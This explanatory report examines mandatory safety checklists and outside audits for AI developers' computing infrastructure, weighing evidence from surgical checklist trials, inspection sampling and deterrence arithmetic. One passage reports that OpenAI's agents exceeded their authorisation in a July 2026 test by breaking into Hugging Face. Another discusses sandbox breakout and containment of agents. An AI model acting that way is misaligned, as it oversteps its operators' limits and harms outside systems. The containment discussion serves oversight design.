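# Mandatory safety checklists and audits for AI lab infrastructure: design and evidence of effect

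## What a checklist-and-audit regime is and what it would cover at an AI developer

Under a checklist-and-audit regime, an organisation must carry out a published list of safety steps, and someone outside the organisation checks that it did. Nuclear plants, electricity companies, health insurers and shops that take payment cards work under such regimes. Researchers and governments now propose similar regimes for companies that build the most capable AI systems, particularly for the computers they use to train, test and run their models. Some proposals would be legally binding, while others, such as the White House accord of September 2026, rely on voluntary promises.

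Nearly all the evidence on whether such regimes reduce harm comes from other fields. There appears to be no controlled study of one at an AI developer, and little of such a regime exists yet to study. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing in which outside experts with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards. They write that such auditing "does not yet exist", but count a few early reviews as first steps at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. One is a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of a sabotage risk report by the AI company Anthropic.

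### The terms

A checklist is a fixed list of steps or conditions that someone confirms at a set moment, as when a lifeguard checks before opening a pool that the rescue ring is on its hook, the drain covers are in place and the telephone works. Most items refer to a control, which is a single technical or organisational safeguard that a rule can require and an outsider can check, such as the lock on a pharmacy's medicine cabinet. For computer systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *security control* ties the idea to protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A standard is a published set of controls that others use to judge an organisation, as a building inspector uses the wiring code to judge a house.

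An audit is a structured examination of whether a system's stated controls exist and work, carried out by people who do not run the system. An outside accountant's review of a charity's books is one example. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of checking, adds that someone must define the requirements before the audit begins. Without them, an auditor can offer an opinion but has nothing to measure the organisation against.

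Regulators use "inspection" to mean a visit or test by a public authority that can lead to a penalty, such as a health officer's visit to a restaurant kitchen. Standards bodies use the word more loosely. ISO's plain-language guide *Conformity assessment*, for example, applies it to regular checks of fire extinguishers.

A certificate, such as the one behind the organic label on a carton of milk, is an independent body's statement that an organisation meets a standard. In a self-attestation, the organisation makes that statement itself with no outside check, as a traveller does on a customs form. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the now closed International Accreditation Forum, includes information security and food safety among its examples of certification. The forum's page *Self certification is not a real thing* criticises firms that blur the distinction and dismisses "self-certification"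 as a catchphrase, though it allows that a company which openly declares its own compliance is being candid.

Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, if an AI developer hires a consultant and controls the consultant's work, the result counts as the developer checking itself, not as an outside audit. The vocabulary also specifies that a certificate provides assurance that the organisation met the requirements, but no legal guarantee.

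### The regime as a loop

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared US security regimes across several industries and found the same four elements in all of them: an institution with the authority and skill to run the regime, a set of requirements, and means of verifying and enforcing compliance. Compliance was less consistent where one element was weak. The elements work as a loop. Suppose a rule requires staff to confirm that the test environment has no route to the public internet before any test in which a model attacks a practice target.

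The loop begins when a legislature, regulator or industry body writes that rule. The rule can prescribe a specific safeguard, down to the firewall setting, or state only the required result and let engineers choose the means. Prescribing the safeguard leaves less room for interpretation, while stating only the result suits unusual systems better but makes the auditor's judgement harder. Either way, the checklist can leave out something important. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) surveyed the most widely used security standards and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. For instance, those standards assume that the network has points where a device can inspect traffic, but the links between AI chips have no such points. A developer could therefore meet every requirement of an ordinary standard and still leave those links unmonitored.

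Next, staff carry out the steps or find a way round them. When FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, fell behind with its authorisations, some federal agencies used uncertified services. A research team with a deadline and a slow approval queue would have a similar motive to start the test before confirming the firewall setting.

Staff and machines produce records such as signed confirmations, configuration files and network traffic logs. An accurate record can still mislead because it describes the system at an earlier time. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft NIST publication, that traditional auditing works from "point-in-time snapshots", while AI developers update models often and spread data over many stores. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this problem configuration drift. If an engineer enables a new tool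 or loosens a filter, a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

An outsider then examines the records and, ideally, the system. This audit can miss problems if its tools are poor or its scope is too narrow. Mitch and colleagues report that some of the automated scanners assessors used to verify compliance with the payment card industry's security standard did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities in independent evaluations, and that businesses with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. In 2024, the inspector general of the US health department found that the department's audits of health-data security were too narrow to assess properly whether electronic records were safe.

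An audit finding needs a consequence, such as a deadline for repairs, a fine or the loss of a permit. For years the North American electricity industry's reliability and security standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them. In 2005 Congress gave the industry's overseer the power to penalise such companies. Enforcement also needs enough staff. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators enforcing the US health-data rules fell by 30 percent, to 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.

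Finally, someone revises the checklist to reflect what audits and accidents have revealed. This step is the easiest to put off, because nothing visibly breaks when it is skipped. A review of the US programme for high-risk chemical plants found that the responsible department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and that some plants considered the standards no longer relevant to them. AI hardware and software change much faster than chemical plants do, so a checklist for AI developers would presumably become outdated sooner.

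These cases show that each failure happens, but not how often. Mitch and colleagues present the regimes as sources of good and bad lessons rather than as models to copy.

### Measuring steps and measuring harm

A process measure tracks whether people did the required steps. Examples include the share of test runs that began with a signed checklist and the share of machines with current firmware. An outcome measure tracks the harm those steps are meant to prevent, such as stolen models or outside systems that a model entered without permission. Process measures are much easier to collect because every test run provides data, whereas a theft may happen only once in several years or never be discovered.

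A checklist can have a high completion rate without reducing harm. Staff may sign without looking, or they may faithfully complete steps that have little to do with how accidents happen. In the payment card scans, for example, a certified business had a perfect score on the process measure but could still be highly vulnerable to attack. Comparing firms introduces a different error, because careful firms tend to complete their checklists and also to avoid accidents for many other reasons. High completion and low harm would therefore go together even if the checklist did nothing.

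Outcome measures show most directly whether a regime works, but they would provide little data at AI developers for a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of a serious theft in a given year. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If a new regime halves each developer's risk, that chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. A year without thefts is the likelier result in both cases, so one such year is weak evidence that the regime worked. Better detection can also distort the count. If auditors force companies to keep better logs, the companies will notice thefts they would once have missed, and the recorded number may rise while the true number falls.

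Outcome data is scarce outside AI too. Mitch and colleagues could not say which of the older regimes gave the best security, because so little information is public about how well the companies under them fared. The case for a regime at AI developers therefore rests for now on results from other fields, on incidents, and on argument.

### The parts of the infrastructure

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones: computing, storage, management and access. They leave out the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and personnel, which a complete regime would also have to cover.

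The training cluster sits in the computing zone. It consists of many accelerators (chips specialised for AI arithmetic), joined by networks fast enough for tens of thousands or more to work as a single computer. At that scale, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Operators therefore save the model's state frequently.

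Each of those saved copies is a checkpoint, and it goes into the storage zone with the training data and the finished model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is both a way to recover a long training run and a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoint systems or access to them. An auditor who asks only where the final weights are kept would miss the checkpoints saved during training.

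The management plane is the set of systems used to administer the rest of the infrastructure. They handle job scheduling, access rights, firmware and the remote control of machines. One component is the baseboard management controller, a small processor on a server's motherboard that works independently of the operating system. An administrator can use it remotely to restart the server, change how it boots or install new firmware. An intruder can do the same, and malicious firmware can remain after the operating system is reinstalled or the disk is replaced. The foundation warns that a compromise here can spread across a whole cluster, and recommends treating the management network as part of the most sensitive tier.

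A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a model can run code or be tested without reaching other systems. Developers usually build sandboxes in software, on hardware that also does other work, so the isolation is only as reliable as that software. Guo and Tomlinson list "breakout" attacks, in which a program escapes its container or virtual machine and gains access to the host.

Requests to the public-facing systems arrive at a gateway in the access zone. The gateway checks each user's identity, limits their usage, filters some content and passes requests to a machine that runs the model. The gateway also matters for model theft, because someone who sends enough queries can use the answers to train a cheaper imitation.

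This public side is also the easiest for an outsider to examine, so an auditor may assess it correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer may defend its public interface well but its storage for model weights poorly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the gateway's filters. A developer also keeps internal research versions, previews for partners and tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the riskiest system may well be one that no customer has seen.

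Split ownership also complicates coverage. Many developers rent capacity in other companies' data centres, so the developer may not control the firmware and the data-centre operator may not control the sandbox. If the checklist does not name the party responsible for each control, each may assume that the other has dealt with it. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres still lack established standards and guidelines.

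### Security and containment

A regime for this infrastructure could serve two aims. The first is security, which means keeping people from stealing or altering models. The second is containment, which means keeping a model's actions within what its operators authorised. OpenAI's agents exceeded their authorisation during a test in July 2026, when they broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction between information security failures, which include theft and sabotage, and unintended system behaviour, which includes loss of control.

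The distinction matters because a thief has to get in, while a model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks through software tools, already has whatever access its operators gave it. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among the "insiders" of a data centre because the agents are autonomous. Some controls work against both threats. For example, a cap on the data that can leave the building slows anyone copying weights and limits what an agent can send out. But encrypting stored weights does not stop an agent from using its legitimate access for something nobody asked for, and requiring human approval before an agent takes a drastic action does not stop a thief. Preventing theft and controlling a model can also conflict, because watching a model closely requires detailed logs of its work, which are themselves worth stealing.

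To judge security, auditors would need evidence of who can read or change the weights, and through which machines. To judge containment, they would need evidence of what a model could reach during a given run, what it did reach, and who could stop it. Existing standards help much more with security. Even the Foundation for American Innovation's analysis of gaps in those standards focuses on threats from hostile states and sophisticated insiders, so a developer that closed every gap it lists would make theft and sabotage harder but would improve containment only where the controls overlap.

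## How checklists work and what hospital trials show

A safety checklist is meant to keep people who already know their jobs from leaving out a step because they are tired, are interrupted, or assume a colleague has done it. Hospitals have run large studies of whether checklists prevent harm, a few of them randomised, and the results conflict. Deaths fell by almost half in the most famous study but hardly changed in a much larger one. This evidence applies to AI developers only by analogy, and the reasons for the conflict are more useful to them than any single result.

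### Design

In the usual account, the modern checklist began in 1935, after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight in Ohio. An experienced crew had taken off with the controls still locked. Pilots then wrote short lists for each stage of a flight because they thought flying the aircraft involved too many steps for anyone to remember.

Around 1990, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener studied how airline crews use checklists and distinguished two methods. With a read-and-do list, a pilot reads an item, carries it out and then reads the next. With a confirming list, the crew set up the aircraft from memory and then read the list aloud to check their work. A read-and-do list suits a rare emergency, when nobody remembers the steps, but a skipped line usually means a skipped step. A confirming list gives the crew two chances to get each step right, but they may answer from memory of having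 done a step instead of looking. At an AI developer, a read-and-do list would suit recovery from a suspected theft of model weights, while a confirming list would suit the start of a routine test run.

The best-known hospital checklist is the World Health Organization's 2008 Surgical Safety Checklist, which Haynes, Weiser and colleagues describe and test in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009). It has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three fixed pauses. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm who the patient is, that the surgical site is marked, and that the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, is on and working. Just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon tells the others what could go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had antibiotics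 within the past hour or does not need them. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms aloud that the needle and sponge counts are complete.

Each pause comes shortly before a mistake becomes hard to undo. An unconscious patient cannot correct the name on a chart, and a missing sponge is far easier to retrieve while the patient is still in the operating room. If staff may fill in a list at any time, including afterwards, it loses this advantage.

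Anyone in the room can check some of the 19 items, such as whether the oximeter is working. Other items, such as the surgeon's estimate of blood loss, only prompt a conversation. An outsider can verify the first kind in seconds but would struggle to judge whether a team had a real discussion. Haynes and colleagues tracked six concrete steps but could not measure how often teams held the introductions and briefings. An auditor of an AI developer would have the same difficulty, and the items that are easiest to audit may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

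Designers of medical checklists generally want them short. The Harvard School of Public Health's announcement of the WHO results, *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, recommends that lists be extremely simple and that hospitals try them out in real conditions. A consultancy newsletter, Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, adds that a list need not include many items that people seldom forget. Neither offers a trial comparing long lists with short ones, so this is professional judgement. The argument for short lists is that someone who reads ten lines that are always true will soon answer the eleventh without looking. A mandatory list would still tend to grow, because someone can propose a new item after every accident, and few officials would want to be responsible for deleting an old one.

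Someone must also have the authority to hold up the work at a pause. In the intensive-care programme that Peter Pronovost and colleagues ran in Michigan, a nurse could stop a doctor who skipped a hygiene step while inserting a catheter. Otherwise, the nurse could only have recorded the omission. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a junior engineer who can delay a senior researcher's test run because a checklist item is unanswered.

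### The arithmetic of omission

If a careful worker does each step of a 20-step task 99 percent of the time, and omissions are independent of one another, she will complete all 20 steps about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). With 50 steps, that falls to about 61 percent. At the same rate of omission, a developer that started 1,000 test runs a year with a 20-step setup would start about 180 of them with at least one step missing.

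A confirming list that catches nine omissions out of ten cuts the failure rate for each step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and raises the chance of a complete run to 0.999²⁰, or about 98 percent. If checking becomes so habitual that it catches only one omission in ten, the chance is 0.991²⁰, or about 83 percent, which is hardly better than having no list. The developer would hold 1,000 signed checklists in both cases, so the records would look the same.

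Real omissions are not independent. Before the eight hospitals adopted the WHO checklist, Haynes and colleagues found that staff assessed the patient's airway in 64 percent of operations, used a pulse oximeter in 94 percent, gave antibiotics correctly in 56 percent, confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site aloud in 54 percent, and completed the sponge count in 85 percent. If these steps were independent, about 15 percent of patients would have received all five. Yet 34 percent received those five and a sixth that the researchers tracked, a precaution for operations with heavy bleeding. Part of the gap arises because some steps did not apply to every patient, but omissions also clustered by hospital. One hospital completed all the steps for 94 percent of its patients, while two did so for none.

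When omissions cluster, auditors who rely on samples can miss a team that omits nearly everything, because the company's average completion rate can hide it. Clustering also weakens the case for the second check, since the hurry that makes someone forget a step is likely to make the person reading the list careless too.

### The surgical studies

Haynes and colleagues followed patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to a district hospital in rural Tanzania, in 2007 and 2008. They enrolled 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. The paper reports P values but no confidence intervals, which are, loosely, the ranges of true effects that fit the data. A rough calculation from the totals, ignoring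 differences between hospitals, gives a fall of 0.7 percentage points in deaths (95 percent interval 0.2 to 1.2) and 4.0 points in complications (2.7 to 5.3).

At one hospital, the checklist plausibly reduced infections by improving the use of antibiotics. Staff gave antibiotics correctly in 30 percent of the operations that needed them before the checklist was introduced and in 96 percent afterwards, and the rate of surgical wound infection fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Three hospitals in the study began encouraging staff to give antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. The checklist had prompted this change in how they organised their work, and the change probably helped more than reading the list aloud.

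At another hospital, staff completed all six tracked steps for 94 percent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The briefings may have helped, or staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having a data collector in the room did not account for the overall improvement, but staff would have known about the study either way. Researchers have to exclude this effect, but a regulator might welcome it because audits are partly meant to make people feel observed, though it would presumably last only as long as the observation did.

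A much larger test followed in Ontario, Canada, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. Every hospital adopted one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared 109,341 procedures before adoption with 106,370 after it, at 101 hospitals. Adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death was 0.71 percent before (interval 0.66 to 0.76) and 0.65 percent after (0.60 to 0.70). The odds ratio (1 means no change) was 0.91 for death (0.80 to 1.03) and 0.97 for complications (0.90 to 1.03). Neither change was statistically significant.

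The confidence interval for deaths in Ontario is compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds, so accounts that treat the province as proof that checklists do nothing go too far. Preventing a fifth of all surgical deaths would be well worthwhile. For that province and that way of introducing the list, the data do rule out anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study. The complication figures are weaker evidence than the deaths, because Urbach and colleagues took them from administrative records, which miss or misclassify some complications. The overall complication rate in those records before the list was introduced was 3.9 percent, against 11.0 percent in the eight-hospital study, where trained staff checked each patient for complications.

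Ontario is also the closest of these cases to a legal requirement on AI developers. A coordinator within each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether a team had completed the list, and the hospital reported the total. Urbach and colleagues describe no outside check of those figures, so the province tested self-attestation with publication, not a checklist with audits. The other surgical studies also didn't test whether outside examination, such as an accreditation survey, makes a checklist work better.

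Both studies compare one period with another, so anything else that changed in between could distort their results. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, tried to address this with a stepped-wedge randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, a design in which every group eventually receives the treatment, in random order. Five surgical specialties began without the checklist, and after three months they adopted it one by one, three to four weeks apart. During the rollout, some specialties were using the checklist while others were not, so the researchers could compare them over the same period.

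Complications fell from 19.9 percent of operations without the list to 11.5 percent with it, a difference of 8.4 percentage points (interval 6.3 to 10.5). The 11.5 percent figure covers only the 2,263 operations in which staff completed all three parts of the list, and excludes 820 in which they completed some of it or none. Excluding these weakens the randomised comparison, because staff may skip the list when a patient is in immediate danger. With all 3,083 operations included, the fall was still large, at 7.5 points (5.5 to 9.5). Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15), although they fell significantly at the smaller of the two hospitals.

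The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence than either before-and-after study, but its reported confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The trial randomised the order of only five groups, so it had far fewer independent units than its thousands of operations. The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedic surgery making up 33 percent of operations without the checklist and 55 percent of those with it. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency and the passage of time, and the effect remained. In their final model, the odds of a complication were almost twice as high without the checklist as with it.

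Ramsay and colleagues analysed 6.8 million operations performed in Scotland between 2000 and 2014. They found that deaths after surgery had fallen by 36.6 percent since the WHO surgical checklist was introduced in 2008, to 0.46 per 100 procedures, according to *Post-surgical deaths in Scotland fall by a third* (2019), a news report from the medical defence organisation MDDUS. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national patient-safety programme, so the programme as a whole may have caused the fall. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the study and had led the introduction of the WHO checklist, praised a "multi-year effort" in the Scottish Government's *Fall in post-surgical deaths*.

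Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, matched 29,250 pairs of similar patients at a teaching hospital in Chile. One patient in each pair had surgery before the hospital adopted the checklist in September 2009, and the other had surgery after. The odds of death were lower in the later group (odds ratio 0.73, interval 0.61 to 0.89). Matching accounted for differences in age, illness and type of surgery, but not for other improvements the hospital may have made between 2005 and 2012. The researchers also did not measure whether teams used the checklist properly. Wound infections, which timely antibiotics should reduce, did not fall significantly (odds ratio 1.13, interval 0.94 to 1.37), which is some evidence against the checklist as the cause of the lower death rate.

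### Childbirth and intensive care

A randomised trial of a childbirth checklist in India (Semrau et al., 2017) gave the clearest evidence that staff can follow more of a checklist's steps without reducing harm. Birth attendants who were coached to use the list carried out more of the listed practices than those at comparison facilities, but deaths did not fall. Randomisation makes it much less likely that changes in the facilities or patients explain this result, as they could in an ordinary before-and-after study.

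One possible reading is that the survival of mothers and babies depended on things other than the steps on the list. A birth attendant can wash her hands and take a temperature but still lack the skill, drugs or nearby hospital needed for a dangerous birth. Likewise, staff at an AI developer can confirm before every run that a sandbox is switched on, but that check will not contain a model that can exploit a flaw in the sandbox.

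Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, tubes that run into a large vein, fell steeply in Michigan's intensive-care units after the units introduced a new programme. The programme combined a short list of hygiene steps with training and gave nurses the power to stop the procedure. Many people took the result as evidence for the list, although the list was only one part of the programme and the study had no comparison group.

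England then ran its own version, called Matching Michigan. Infections fell there too, but they were already falling, and the programme did not clearly speed up the decline. Comparing infections only at the start and end of the programme would have made it look like an impressive success. If infections fall by 10 percent a year for unrelated reasons, a programme with no effect will appear to have cut them by 19 percent after two years.

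The wider intensive-care literature is largely inconclusive. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* covered five intensive-care studies and rated all of them at high risk of bias. Some showed shorter hospital stays or better compliance with certain care processes, but the results were inconsistent.

### Recorded and actual completion

The simplest explanation for the Ontario result is that teams ticked the boxes without doing the steps. Hospitals there reported using the list in 92 percent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 percent after that. In early 2013 almost all large community hospitals reported 99 or 100 percent. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape wrote an editorial to accompany the study, and the trade publication The Hospitalist summarised his view under the heading *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

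Researchers have found much lower completion rates than Ontario's hospitals reported. In the Norwegian trial, where nurses recorded completion during the operation, teams completed the whole list 73 percent of the time. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made the list mandatory but fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. Even at the eight hospitals in the original study, which had volunteered and each had a full-time data collector, patients received all six tracked steps only 57 percent of the time after the list was introduced. These figures come from different hospitals and measure slightly different things, so they can't be used to calculate how much Ontario's hospitals exaggerated. Still, it is hard to believe that a whole province did so much better than hospitals under study.

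Ontario's health ministry published each hospital's checklist completion rate by name, which gave hospitals a reason to record checklists as complete whether or not staff had completed them. A hospital that honestly reported 80 percent would have looked bad next to one that reported 99 percent. A rule that made AI developers publish the share of test runs with a signed checklist would create the same incentive.

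The link between ticking the checklist and doing the safety steps also looks weak in Madagascar, where the charity Mercy Ships and the health ministry trained 427 staff at 21 hospitals. White, Baxter and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation*, questioned 183 people three to four months later, and 65 percent said they always used the whole list. People who reported using the list more also reported counting instruments more, but the researchers found no statistically significant link for any other safety step, including checking the patient's identity and giving antibiotics. This evidence is suggestive at best, because both answers came from the same questionnaire and, after the researchers removed incomplete forms, only 103 remained, too few to detect a modest link.

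Comparing operations with completed checklists to operations without them can exaggerate the checklist's effect, because the patients may differ in how sick they are. A team rushing a bleeding patient into surgery is likely to skip the list, and such a patient is likely to die for reasons unrelated to it. Urbach and colleagues report that at the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by more than three-quarters for patients whose teams had completed the list (odds ratio 0.23, interval 0.16 to 0.33) and rose for patients whose teams had not used it (1.57, interval 1.31 to 1.89). Reading a list aloud could not plausibly have so large an effect, and Urbach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to selection.

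### Imposed and supported adoption

Defenders of the checklist reply that Ontario imposed it without enough help. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original WHO study, the studies that found large effects either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists that followed the patient from admission to discharge. Ontario required no formal team training, though 97 of its 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, before the deadline put pressure on them, did no better than late adopters, which suggests that enthusiasm was not decisive.

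Studies of team training have had mixed results. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) includes a Connecticut study in which 23.6 percent of earlier patients had an adverse event. The rate was 15.9 percent where teams had only the training and 8.2 percent where they also used the checklist. The last group had only 73 patients, about six of whom had an adverse event, so two or three more cases would have changed the rate considerably.

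A British study with a better design, reported in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016), gave surgical teams a training course and six weeks of coaching. Their complication rate rose from 21.5 to 26.8 percent, while the rate in a comparison group fell from 27.1 to 25.7 percent over the same months. The Indian childbirth trial also provided coaching. Support seems to help people do the steps, but the evidence that it helps checklists reduce deaths is much weaker. Support is probably necessary where staff lack equipment, as in Madagascar, where no hospital had enough pulse oximeters until the trainers donated some.

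### Baseline risk

A checklist cannot prevent many deaths in hospitals where few patients die. In the eight-hospital study, the death rate fell from 2.1 to 1.0 percent at the four hospitals in poorer countries. At the four in rich countries, it fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which was not statistically significant. The Ontario patients were also at low risk, and about 60 percent went home the same day.

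Low baseline risk does not seem to have hidden a large effect of the checklist in Ontario, because such an effect should have appeared among higher-risk patients. Inpatients' risk of death was 1.71 percent before the checklist, slightly above the average in the eight-hospital study, and fell only to 1.58 percent. Among emergency patients, the risk fell from 4.51 to 4.12 percent. Both relative falls were under 10 percent, and neither was statistically significant.

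The difference between developing and developed countries is also less certain than reviews suggest. de Jager and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and concluded that deaths fell significantly in 75 percent of those from developing nations and in none of those from developed ones. But their table attributes to Jordan a fall in deaths from 1.0 percent to zero that Haynes and colleagues recorded at a hospital in a high-income country. It also includes a Dutch study in which deaths fell significantly once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.73 to 0.98). Checklists may well help more where practice is poor to begin with, and the antibiotic figures support that idea, but it does not follow that they save no lives in wealthy hospitals.

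How much a checklist can help an AI developer depends on how often staff now omit each step. An item on isolating test runs could prevent many omissions if engineers isolate only 60 percent of runs correctly, but it will prevent few if they already isolate 99.9 percent, although a single omission could still be serious. There are no public data on these rates for any major developer. Regulators would learn more by measuring them before mandating a checklist than by starting afterwards.

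### Time and background trends

The timing of measurement can bias the result in either direction. De Jager and colleagues point out that early results may overstate a checklist's benefits, because staff are still paying attention to it, or may miss them, because habits take time to change. Haynes and colleagues resumed collecting data in the first week of use. Urbach and colleagues waited three months and then measured for three more, and found similar results with longer and shorter windows. Studies that follow hospitals for years are rarer. In one that de Jager and colleagues summarise, the rate of repeat operations for infection fell from 3.0 to 1.6 percent soon after the hospital introduced the checklist and was still 1.7 percent two years later. Deaths there did not fall in any of the three follow-up periods.

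Background improvement is a more serious problem for the favourable studies, as Matching Michigan showed. Auckland City Hospital was one of the original eight hospitals. A later study of about 20,000 of its patients, which Qaiser and colleagues summarise, found that outcomes improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the hospital adopted the list. Patients in the later group spent on average one more day alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after surgery, but some or all of that gain may be due to the existing trend rather than the list.

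The same trend makes Ontario's result more convincing. If surgery was already getting safer, a before-and-after comparison should have favoured the checklist, yet the Ontario study found no significant change. Haynes and colleagues argue that the fall in their own study was too large to be likely to come from a general trend in under a year. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the Hawthorne effect or the choice of hospitals.

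### Which results reach print

The results from Ontario's individual hospitals show how published studies could give a misleading picture. Complications fell significantly at six of the 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three. At a 5 percent significance threshold, about five hospitals would show a significant change by chance alone. If each hospital had studied itself, the six that improved would have been more likely to write a paper, and journals would have been more likely to accept it. Readers would then have found six successes and perhaps one failure, even though complications across the province did not clearly change.

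Reviews that count studies also have this bias and can add their own. De Jager and colleagues, who counted only statistically significant changes, found that deaths fell in four of the 18 studies that measured them and rose in one, while complications fell in ten of 20 and rose in one. Only four of their 25 studies had a comparison group observed over the same period. Qaiser and colleagues reported that deaths decreased in 12 of 13 studies, but their count seems to include any decrease, however small, and so to treat Ontario as a success. Where surgery is getting safer every year, most before-and-after studies will show a decrease even if the checklist has no effect.

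Randomised trials are less exposed to these problems, but there are few of them. Besides the Norwegian trial, de Jager and colleagues found one other, with 700 patients at a hospital in India. In that trial, 10 percent of patients died without the checklist and 5.7 percent died with it, a difference of about 15 people if the two groups were of equal size. The total complication rate did not differ significantly. The Norwegian trial therefore found a clear reduction in complications and the Indian trial found a reduction in deaths, but neither confirmed the other's main result.

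If AI developers could choose when to report on their own checklists, the published evidence would be skewed in a similar way, because companies pleased with their results would publish them and the rest would have little reason to. Ontario's study avoided this problem because the province already held death records for every hospital, including those that would never have volunteered for research. A regulator could get similarly complete data by requiring every developer covered by a rule to report the same incidents in the same way, starting before the rule takes effect.

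## How inspections detect and deter violations

None of the surgical studies tested whether an outside examiner makes a checklist work better. Research on workplace and hospital inspections comes closer to testing this. An examiner can reduce harm by finding faults that someone then repairs, and an organisation that expects a visit may take more care to avoid faults. Simple formulas describe both effects, and field studies give a rough idea of their size, but those studies concern harms far more common than the theft or escape of an AI model.

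### The chance of finding a fault

An auditor rarely has time to check everything, so she checks a sample. If a share p of a developer's servers has some fault, such as outdated firmware, and she picks n servers at random, the probability that none of them has the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. Her chance of finding at least one faulty server is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 5 percent of the servers are faulty and she checks 30, the chance is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. To reach 95 percent, she would have to check 59. The size of the data centre hardly affects these chances as long as she samples a small fraction of its servers.

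Sampling is much less likely to find uncommon faults. If one server in 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 30 has only a 3 percent chance of including a faulty one, and an auditor would have to check about 3,000 servers for a 95 percent chance. An auditor who checks 30 servers and finds nothing wrong can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 10 percent are faulty. That may be good enough for outdated firmware, but not for controls where a single failure can cause harm, as when one forgotten machine connects a test environment to the internet. For those controls, the auditor has to check every item, which usually means automating the check.

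The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault she examines. If her test catches only half of them, her chance of finding a fault in the first example falls from 79 to 53 percent. She must also choose the 30 servers herself, because the developer could select only servers without faults.

Clustering can lower the chance of detection even further. Suppose a developer has 20 research teams of equal size, and one never isolates its test runs, so 5 percent of all runs are faulty. An auditor who draws 30 records at random from the whole company has a 79 percent chance of finding a faulty run. If she instead visits one randomly chosen team and reads 30 of its records, which is more convenient, her chance is 5 percent.

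### The price of a violation

Economists usually model deterrence by comparing the cost of complying, C, with the expected penalty, which is the penalty F multiplied by the chance q that an inspector catches the violation. A firm that cares only about money complies when q × F is greater than C. For example, a control might cost $2 million a year, and an inspector might visit one year in four, with a 79 percent chance of finding the violation on each visit. Then q is about 0.20 a year, and the penalty has to exceed about $10 million. If the inspector visits every year, a penalty of a little over $2.5 million is enough.

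Most regulators inspect far less often than that. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts visit fewer than one in every 100 workplaces under their authority. Even if those visits were random and never missed a violation, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the cost of complying. But the formula leaves out other reasons to comply. Accidents are expensive, many managers obey the law as a matter of course, and few managers know the true value of q.

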